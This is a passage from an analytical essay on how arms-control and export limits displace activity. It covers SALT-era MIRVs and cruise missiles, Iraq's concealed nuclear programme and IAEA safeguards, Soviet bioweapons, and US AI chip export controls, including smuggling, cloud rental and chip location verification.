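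The case for displacement is stronger on the Soviet side. The Soviet Union had been building silos quickly, so the freeze may have prevented some further construction. It first flight-tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in the mid-1970s. But its designers had been working since about 1970 on the missiles that carried them, and the American example gave it a reason to want MIRVs with or without a treaty. The freeze probably made it somewhat more attractive to put several warheads on each missile, but it seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the Soviet move to MIRVs.

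Cruise missiles, in which neither side had much interest before the agreement, are a clearer example of displacement. Soon after the signing, the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Congress for money to develop a long-range cruise missile for submarines, partly because the agreement did not cover these weapons, which fly like aircraft. Funding was small at first, but the programme grew. Cruise missiles became a serious problem for later negotiators because they were small and easy to hide, and could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

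The growth in warheads not only made the freeze look ineffective but could also reward striking first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 silos and one warhead on every missile. An attacker has to use at least one missile for each one it destroys, so it gains nothing by going first. With three warheads per missile, one missile can threaten three silos, and the side that strikes first may come out ahead. The number of launchers was therefore a poor measure of danger by the late 1970s, even though both sides could still count them accurately.

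The negotiators of SALT II, the next agreement, found a way to limit warheads without looking inside the missiles. They agreed that if a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. They also forbade either side to test existing types with more warheads than before. The counting rule overcounted in some cases, but each side could verify it with satellites and tracking stations. Carter and Brezhnev signed the agreement in June 1979, nine years after the first Minuteman III went into its silo.

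## Inspected sites and hidden ones: Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Iraq had to break a promise to pursue a bomb, whereas the test ban and the missile freeze had left the superpowers' less visible activity legal. In 1969 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to build nuclear weapons. It also accepted regular visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Yet during the 1980s it spent billions of dollars on a secret bomb programme, partly on the same site as the reactors the inspectors were visiting. The inspections probably influenced which route to a bomb Iraq took, but there is little sign that they were the reason it hid the programme.

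### What the inspectors checked

Before 1991, each government declared its nuclear material and where it kept it, and IAEA inspectors counted and measured that material to check that none was missing. The agency calls these checks safeguards. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, point out that safeguards covered declared material rather than buildings. If a government said that a laboratory contained no nuclear material, inspectors did not go in.

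Inspections in Iraq mainly covered four places at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad: two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Inspectors visited them twice a year. They made up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992) in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the IAEA had no hard information.

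The agency had the power to demand a "special inspection" to see more, but it had never used it, and Davis and Kay found no record of any treaty member requesting one in Iraq. The agency's directors also refused, as a matter of policy, to work with intelligence agencies. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, blames governments in general for assuming that a country that signed the treaty would comply with it.

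Even the list of material had gaps. Niger and Brazil, which had not yet joined the treaty, had no duty to tell the agency what they sold. The IAEA (1997) later established that Iraq had not reported 139 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger or 24 tonnes of uranium dioxide from Brazil, some of which went into the secret programme. Iraqi scientists also cheated by loading uranium into a model fuel bundle meant only for display, running it in an inspected Soviet-built reactor and extracting about three grams of plutonium.

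### The hidden plants

To make a uranium bomb, a country has to enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1% in natural uranium to about 90%. By its own account, Iraq decided at the end of 1981 to rely mainly on electromagnetic separation. In this method, a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter ones curve more sharply, so a collector can catch them separately. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it for a more economical one. Davis and Kay describe the failure to consider that Iraq might use it as a major intelligence error.

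Iraq's planners at first left out centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas, because they were technically harder and required equipment under export controls. Electromagnetic separation needed nothing that suppliers were barred from selling. The state electricity company ordered the huge iron cores for the magnets from a European foundry, in a rough form to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi workshops finished them. Iraq also gave up on a third method, gaseous diffusion, partly because the purchases would have attracted attention. Export controls clearly helped push Iraq towards a method that nobody was watching, although it was slow and expensive.

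| Site | Purpose | Progress by January 1991 | When Iraq admitted the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha, undeclared buildings | Developing electromagnetic separation | 640 g of uranium, enriched to 7.2% on average | July 1991 |
| Tarmiya | Industrial electromagnetic plant | 8 of 70 large separators partly working; 685 g at 3% | July 1991 |
| Ash Sharqat | Duplicate of Tarmiya | Buildings about 80% complete, no separators | July 1991 |
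| Rashdiya | Developing centrifuges | A prototype had run on uranium gas for about 100 hours | Partly in 1993, more fully in 1995 |
| Al Atheer | Designing and producing weapons | Weapon design unfinished | Partly in October 1991, fully in 1995 |

Davis and Kay estimate that the programme cost $5–10 billion and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad, had no air defences and no rings of fencing, and its power supply ran underground. During the 1991 war, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out. The Americans realised only then that the site was important, and they destroyed it.

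By then Iraq had also turned to centrifuges. In 1987 it moved the team that had been working on gaseous diffusion to Rashdiya, a former research station of the irrigation ministry. A German company, H & H, introduced the team to former employees of a firm that had designed centrifuges for URENCO, the European enrichment company, and they supplied detailed drawings. Export controls now slowed Iraq less than its planners had expected in 1981. Iraq obtained 100 tonnes of a special steel for centrifuge rotors, and documents cited by the United Nations (1997) confirm that its intelligence service handled some of the secret purchasing. When the 1990 embargo held up a machine for making carbon-fibre rotors, Iraq had it rerouted through a trading agency in Singapore, and it got as far as Jordan. UN inspectors concluded that some manufacturers might not have known who the final customer was, but that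 the intermediaries certainly did. Smugglers of AI chips also use front companies to hide the final customer.

### How close Iraq came

Iraq was aiming for its first weapon in 1991, but its own enrichment plants would not have produced enough material for one by then. The IAEA found no sign that they had produced more than a few grams of weapon-grade material. Davis and Kay put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough for a bomb. That seems fast, given that engineers at Tarmiya had been installing about one separator a month. At that pace they would have reached the planned 70 in late 1995, though they might well have sped up, since they had another 17 in assembly. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) estimates that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait, which fits the slower pace better.

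Iraq also had a quicker route to a bomb, using material that inspectors were already checking. The reactor fuel it had bought from France and the Soviet Union contained almost 50 kg of highly enriched uranium, more than Tarmiya was meant to produce in three years. Iraq left this fuel alone for most of the 1980s. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, it started a crash programme to extract the uranium for one or two bombs. IAEA inspectors found the fuel still in place that November. By January 1991 Iraq was ready to begin the extraction, but bombing stopped the work.

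The inspectors' findings in November 1990 were true, but they did not show how close Iraq was to a bomb. Still, safeguards had probably discouraged Iraq from diverting its stored fuel earlier. Iraq spent nine years and several billion dollars trying to make a material it already had in storage, most likely because inspectors would have noticed missing fuel within six months. It may also have wanted a steady supply rather than enough for one or two weapons. After it invaded Kuwait and came under an embargo, it had much less to lose from being caught.

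### Why Iraq hid the work

Iraqi officials blamed Israel for their government's switch from reactors to enrichment. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who appears to have run the secret programme, told inspectors that Iraq had followed every safeguards rule at Osirak, and that the world had neither punished Israel nor compensated Iraq. He said enrichment would also give the country useful industry and trained people. The dates fit the officials' account, since Iraq adopted its enrichment strategy about six months after the strike.

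But these officials had an obvious reason to present the programme as a response to an attack, and Davis and Kay say that Iraq's real intentions at Osirak remain unknown. There are some signs of earlier interest. In *Iraq's calutrons*, Gsponer (2001) recalls concluding in 1979 that Iraq intended to use electromagnetic separation, but this is one physicist's recollection, written years later. The uranium purchases are firmer evidence. Iraq received about 275 tonnes of natural uranium concentrate from Portugal and Niger between June 1980 and February 1981, before the strike. Its research reactors ran on enriched fuel, so it had no obvious civilian use for that much. But it told the IAEA about both shipments, which would be a strange way to begin a secret bomb programme. Perhaps Iraq was keeping its options open, and the strike turned a vague ambition into a large and determined effort.

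The 1981 strike may explain why Iraq put so much money into enrichment, but it only partly explains the secrecy. A country that has promised not to build a bomb has to hide the work from its neighbours and suppliers whether or not inspectors visit. Without safeguards, Iraq would still have had to hide the work from Israel, especially after the strike. It would probably have used the reactor fuel earlier, and it would probably still have built the enrichment plants because it wanted more than one or two bombs. If so, inspections displaced little of the enrichment programme.

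A better argument against the inspections is that they gave false reassurance. Davis and Kay describe Iraq as the first treaty member known to have used the treaty as cover for an all-out effort to build nuclear weapons. A clean inspection record must have helped Iraq deal with suppliers. But governments had other reasons not to look closely. The United States favoured Iraq in its war with Iran, and no government gave the agency evidence that might have justified a special inspection.

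### A secret programme with no inspectors to avoid

The Soviet biological weapons programme helps separate the effect of a ban from the effect of checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing and producing biological weapons but provided no inspectors. Within about two years, the government had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly developed vaccines and medicines while its institutes secretly worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox.

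In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned that Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency, was developing biological weapons only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

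The ban may well have encouraged the Soviet Union to disguise its programme as civilian work. The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons for decades before 1972, and a civilian organisation became much more useful as cover once the work was illegal. But verification cannot have driven the programme underground, because there was none. A government that wants a forbidden weapon has reason to hide it even if nobody has the right to inspect. If anything, the absence of inspectors made hiding easier, since Biopreparat did not have to keep its laboratories ready for a visit.

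Such laboratories would have been harder to inspect than Tarmiya. Daley observes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, whereas 70 giant uranium separators have no innocent use. Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but Daley reports that the talks failed, partly over commercial secrets, research on defences and export controls. The convention still has no permanent verification system.

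### From correct declarations to complete ones

The UN Security Council gave the IAEA much greater powers in Iraq after the 1991 war, including the right to go anywhere. Iraq had to declare everything related to nuclear weapons. On 27 April 1991 it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and one uranium plant, but none of the enrichment plants.

The first inspectors arrived in May and found that someone had stripped the equipment from the buildings at Tarmiya. Iraq claimed the site was a transformer factory, but its power supply was far too large for one. Inspectors of a suspected data centre might also look for such a mismatch. Then a defector described the electromagnetic programme, and aerial photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. On 28 June inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp near Falluja. While guards kept them at the gate, team members climbed a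 water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving from the back. Colleagues drove after the convoy and photographed the magnets, and Iraqi security men fired at the inspectors. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme nine days later.

A government's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by measuring things in known locations, but to check completeness they have to search for things that may not exist, in places nobody has told them about. The old safeguards tested only correctness. The United Nations told the 1991 teams to check both.

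In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that extends the search for undeclared activity to any country that accepts it. It changes the old system in several ways:

- Governments have to declare much more. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that they report on every part of the fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mines to nuclear waste. They also describe every building on a nuclear site and report factories that make centrifuge parts, even if these contain no nuclear material.
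- Inspectors can visit more places. They can normally ask to see any building on a declared site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for an inspection. They can also go to undeclared locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency.
- Inspectors can take environmental samples in these places. Handling uranium leaves microscopic particles on walls and floors that are very hard to clean away. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles to find out whether anyone has enriched the uranium, and by how much.
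- Analysts compare all this with satellite images, trade records and information from other governments, including intelligence, which the agency had once refused.

Baute believes such powers would have prevented Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems right, because inspectors already visiting the reactors could have asked to see the buildings nearby. Tarmiya and Rashdiya would have been harder to detect, since someone would first have had to suspect them. Even with the special powers of 1991, the agency did not learn the full role of Rashdiya until August 1995. Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, fled the country that month, and the government hurried to disclose what he might reveal.

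The Protocol is also voluntary. The Acronym Institute counted six signatories by October 1997. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 136 of the 181 states with comprehensive safeguards had the Protocol in force by the end of 2023, and Timor-Leste followed in 2024. In the rest, the agency lacks the access it needs to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared activity.

No set of inspection powers can guarantee that a declaration is complete. The IAEA warned in 1997 that even its monitoring in Iraq might miss a small group of centrifuges or weapons design work on a computer. It said that how much uncertainty to accept was a political judgement. The choice between three and seven inspections in the 1963 test-ban talks was similar.

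### What inspectors have found since, and where they cannot go

Sampling was useful even before the Protocol existed. In 1992 the IAEA analysed plutonium from North Korea and found that it did not match the country's account of how much it had extracted. The following year the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused and the agency could not force it to grant access. In 1998, the Acronym Institute reports, the agency's members were still urging North Korea to preserve the information needed to check its first declaration.

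South Korea is a more encouraging example. In 2004, after bringing the Protocol into force, it disclosed that its scientists had used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. The quantity was trivial, but inspections of declared material had missed the work, and it came to light because the Protocol required South Korea to declare more.

In Iran, inspectors have usually needed a tip about where to look. An exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. Samples taken the next year contained highly enriched uranium. Iran had claimed to have built its centrifuges without foreign help, but it then admitted importing parts. In 2019 inspectors found particles of processed uranium at an undeclared warehouse in Turquzabad, which Israel had publicly identified the year before. In 2020 Iran blocked access to two other suspected sites for months. When it let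 inspectors in, they found uranium particles there too.

Iraq's later history shows that inspections can also clear a country of suspicion. Inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Baute recalls that while they were away, people accepted the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence without question. In March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month and found no revived programme either.

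Iran is now the most serious case of a country refusing the Additional Protocol. It applied the Protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016, but never ratified it. It stopped applying it in February 2021, after almost three years of renewed American sanctions. Its basic safeguards agreement remained in force, and inspectors kept visiting its declared enrichment plants until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the plants. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. Another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities.

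At the IAEA's board meeting in November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied, in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect. Iran has a point about the timing, since the agency lost access to the bombed sites because of the strikes, not because its inspections had become stricter. But the attacks did not cancel Iran's duties, and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, calls access "Iran's legal obligation" in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Before the strikes, inspectors were tracking more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapon grade. They can no longer confirm that declared material is still at the bombed sites, as they did at Tuwaitha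 in November 1990.

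## US chip export controls: smuggling, front companies and rented computing power

Iraq had promised not to build a bomb, but China never agreed to go without powerful AI chips. The United States imposed that limit alone in October 2022, when it began requiring licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules many times since. The legal duties fall on the people who sell, ship and host the chips. A Chinese company that obtains one breaks no promise its government made, and American inspectors cannot search Chinese data centres for it. Chinese developers and their suppliers have found several ways around the controls, and outside researchers have estimated the scale of most of them. The controls offer more direct evidence of displacement than any other limit on AI.

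### Chips made to fit the rules

The first rule restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, because training a large model needs both. It covered Nvidia's two leading chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes as derivatives launched to comply with the rule. The new chips were about as fast at arithmetic as the originals but had slower links.

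In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls too. Since then the rules have relied mainly on two measures. Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area. It stops designers from getting around the TPP limit by selling several small, dense chips instead of one large one.

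Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370, just under a threshold of 2,400. It had only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory was faster. Memory speed often limits text generation more than arithmetic speed does, so the H20 was poor for training and good for inference. The rule therefore steered Chinese buyers towards inference shortly before inference-time scaling became an important source of capability.

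| Nvidia chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Position under the rules for China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | About 1, with slower links | Made to comply with the 2022 rule, restricted from October 2023 |
| H20 | 0.15, with faster memory | Made to comply in 2023, has needed a licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 1, with faster memory | Licences possible since January 2026 |
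| B300 | About 2.5 | Still restricted |

The government has since loosened the rules as well as tightened them. It blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. Under a rule that followed in January 2026 (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026), officials consider licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that the rule could permit sales of up to a million chips, with about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture for itself this year.

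Nvidia openly and legally sold China cut-down chips in place of the restricted ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, most of them cut-down models. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, reportedly made 200,000 chips that year. American officials could learn the sales volumes from a single American company, Nvidia, and could rewrite the rule when they disliked a chip it had designed.

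### Smuggling

Other suppliers broke the law. In the cases that have reached court, prosecutors describe front companies that bought restricted chips, lied about the final customer and shipped the hardware on through Southeast Asia. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts about $974 million of chips and servers across four federal cases filed within a year.

More than half of that comes from one case. Prosecutors allege that three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which forwarded $510 million worth to China. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), one of the three has pleaded guilty, the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the third is at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. The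 other cases concern a California server business ($300 million), a Texas shell company ($160 million) and a Florida firm with an estate agency's name that exported 400 A100 chips.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan also charged nine people with illegally selling servers to Chinese customers and described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The case involves 130 servers with B300 chips, and 74 of those servers allegedly reached China.

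These cases came to light slowly. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that need authorisation over a mobile network, notes that the controls govern sales but do not verify where chips end up. Investigators had to reconstruct each diversion from shipping and payment records, months or years later. The inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, has also been slow. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say it began in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and officials inspected its premises the same month. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) found that the company was not on the American trade blacklist on 10 November.

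Nobody now seriously disputes that chips are smuggled into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The volume is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most careful estimate. The research group first counted the chips described as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations, which came to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. It then allowed for undetected smuggling and reached a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

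Cruder methods give compatible figures. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warns that the data are probably unreliable. According to Longterm Wiki, CNAS's range for all of 2024 was 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Customs records also show a discrepancy. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large, and prosecutors describe smuggling along the same route.

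American prosecutions cover only a small part of the trade, and far less smuggling than journalists and researchers have documented. At about $30,000 per H100-equivalent, $974 million buys roughly 32,000, or 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can also rent time on a restricted chip in a foreign data centre instead of importing it. Until November 2026 the export rules did not clearly forbid this, and it was mostly a legal substitute for importing chips. The chip stayed in Malaysia or Singapore, and only data crossed the border. At the same Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, called the practice "unacceptable" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

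*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of computing power from American cloud companies. These companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, so they have plenty to rent out. As far as the author knows, they do not tell the government how much of their computing power Chinese customers use.

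The true figure is probably much nearer the bottom of that range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of the total computing power Chinese developers use. One analyst counted the supply, including smuggled chips and Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much China's AI workloads would need and got 2.8 million. They did not compare notes until both had finished, although the second analyst admits that the match could be luck. If either total is roughly right, China cannot be renting 9 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies held about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and domestic production at the end of 2025, or 1.9 million with the median estimate of smuggled chips. Subtracting 1.9 million from the first analyst's total leaves around 800,000 for rental.

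### Chinese chips and thriftier training

Controls on foreign chips also make Chinese ones more attractive, which gave China another reason to continue a chip programme it already had. Huawei launched its first large AI training chip in 2019, three years before the controls, and the Chinese government had been subsidising the industry for even longer. Arms limits similarly gave the Soviet Union another reason to continue its existing programme of missiles that carried several warheads.

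Huawei's output is still small. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Feith also says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach seventeen times by 2027.

Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers arranged the computation to rely less on the links between chips, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. The controls prompted that adaptation, but they don't explain most of the drive for efficiency. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) quotes estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Developers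 with plenty of chips contribute to this decline too, because savings on one model free up chips for the next.

| Response | Kind | Estimated size | What the US government can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-down chips | Legal substitution | About 1 million chips in 2024 | Nearly everything, through Nvidia's sales |
| Smuggling | Hidden violation | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025 | A small part, usually long afterwards |
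| Renting abroad | Legal substitution, but above a threshold a licence is now necessary | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, probably near the low end | Little so far, though cloud companies have the records |
| Chinese chips | Legal substitution, partly under way before | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 | Rough totals |
| Efficient training | Legal substitution, mostly not caused by the controls | Not measurable in chips | What developers publish |

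### How much of the denied computing power came back

Calculating a displacement rate requires an estimate of how much computing power the controls kept out of China. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and domestic production, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts at just over 5% of the world total. Any figure for what they would have had without the controls is a guess. Before the 2023 revision, Nvidia told investors that China and a few other restricted destinations brought in 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. But American companies have since bought enormous numbers of chips, so China's share might have dropped to about 15% without the controls.

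The table applies these shares to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. It assumes that world supply would have been the same, since factories were selling nearly everything they could make. It uses Epoch AI's median of 660,000 for smuggling and the lower bound of 670,000 for rental.

| China's share of world compute without controls | Denied by the controls | Share recovered by smuggling | Share recovered by smuggling and renting |
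|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.8 million | 37% | 74% |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 24% | 48% |
| 25% | 3.8 million | 17% | 35% |

A displacement rate of about one half is therefore a reasonable but rough central guess. In the middle row, the rate rises from 34% to 81% if only the smuggling estimate changes, from the bottom of Epoch AI's range to the top. Some Chinese companies would have rented chips abroad anyway to serve foreign customers, which makes the true rate lower. But the calculation treats H20s and similar chips as unaffected by the controls, and counting them as substitutes for H100s would raise the rate.

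Even if smuggling and renting replaced half of the computing power that the controls blocked, Chinese developers still had well over a million fewer H100-equivalents than they would have had without the controls. In that case, the controls reduced risk unless a smuggled or rented unit of computing power was more than twice as dangerous as one that a Chinese company bought openly.

Renting chips is very unlikely to have moved AI development to places the United States cannot monitor. The operator of a Malaysian data centre has billing records and customers' names, and the United States can press it to cut a customer off. Washington can do nothing similar about a chip in Shanghai. Developers who switched from buying chips to renting them may therefore have become easier to monitor, although the US government made little use of this.

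Smuggled chips are more worrying. Each one probably does less work at first, since smuggled chips tend to arrive in smaller lots and without the maker's support. But Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that some restricted hardware went to institutions the United States had specifically tried to exclude. Barnett adds that smuggled chips often lack the formal records governments would need to trace them, so they could be missing from any chip registry set up by a future treaty. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number of smuggled chips is several times that, although their owners would have to bring them together or connect them before training a model.

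### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred it

Both sides of this debate agree that Chinese companies want more advanced chips than they can get. Feith notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said so in public. The two sides disagree about what the shortage leads to.

Huang argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). On this view, Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia will fund Huawei's improvement, and the United States will lose both sales and influence over Chinese AI. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI developer Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants the Chinese market and Anthropic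 competes with Chinese developers.

So far the figures support Amodei's side. If the United States licensed the sale of a million H200s, China would gain about four times as much computing power as it can make this year. The controls have denied China much more computing power than they have led it to produce, even on the generous assumption that they caused all of Huawei's output. China's falling share of the world's computing power is weaker evidence, because the American building boom would have reduced it anyway.

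Huang's argument is stronger over the long term. A chip industry takes many years to build, and a guaranteed market makes investing in it much safer. If Huawei became competitive in the 2030s, the controls would have given the United States a temporary lead but helped create a rival supplier it could not control. But China was already trying to replace foreign chips, and probably would have continued even if it could buy Nvidia's. The controls may have brought Chinese self-sufficiency forward by some years, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

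DeepSeek's efficiency gains are weaker evidence that the controls backfired. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could use them on far more chips. Chinese developers would have wanted these gains even with more chips, since no leading developer has as many as it would like.

### Closing the gaps

The most important change of 2026 is a rule on rented chips that took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including their indirect owners. Operators that already serve such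 companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule's threshold is a total of 12 million TPP, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s, far below what a frontier training run needs. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot escape the rule just by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable".

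Customer checks are limited because a customer turned away by one provider can divide its work among others or go to another jurisdiction, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out. If it divides the work, no single provider would see the whole project. ChinaTalk argues, correctly, that without customer checks the government cannot know how Chinese companies use American chips at all. But revealing a divided project would also require combining checks from different providers.

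The other weakness is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products and videos for users. The Commerce Department reasons that these do not pose the same threat. But the same chips can be switched to training language models, so enforcing the exemption requires knowing what the chips are computing. This is the distinguishability problem that Vaynman and Volpe found so damaging to arms control.

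The November rule also targets smuggling by requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States. EconoTimes notes that shipments to Malaysia and Singapore in one of the earlier cases had needed no licence. Smugglers may switch to other countries, and the Commerce Department can add those to the list, but presumably only after it detects smuggling through them. Prosecution has also become more vigorous. By November 2026 the Departments of Commerce and Justice counted seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration.

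The government can't tell from any of this where a chip is after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported chips to have some way of checking this. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as the options.

A location check of the last kind could work by timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a key that only it holds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. If the server were in Singapore, such a reply would show that the chip was not in China. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays could explain it. Even a perfect location check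 would not show who was renting the chip.

The chip industry's trade association called such requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia had built location-checking software by December 2025, according to an article cited in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). So feasibility is probably not the main obstacle, although a determined smuggler might be able to defeat a check that works for honest customers.

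Inspections are one of the bill's weaker options. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that inspectors saw dummy servers because the real ones had already gone to China. Even unannounced inspections may fail, since Iraq's convoy near Falluja drove off during one.

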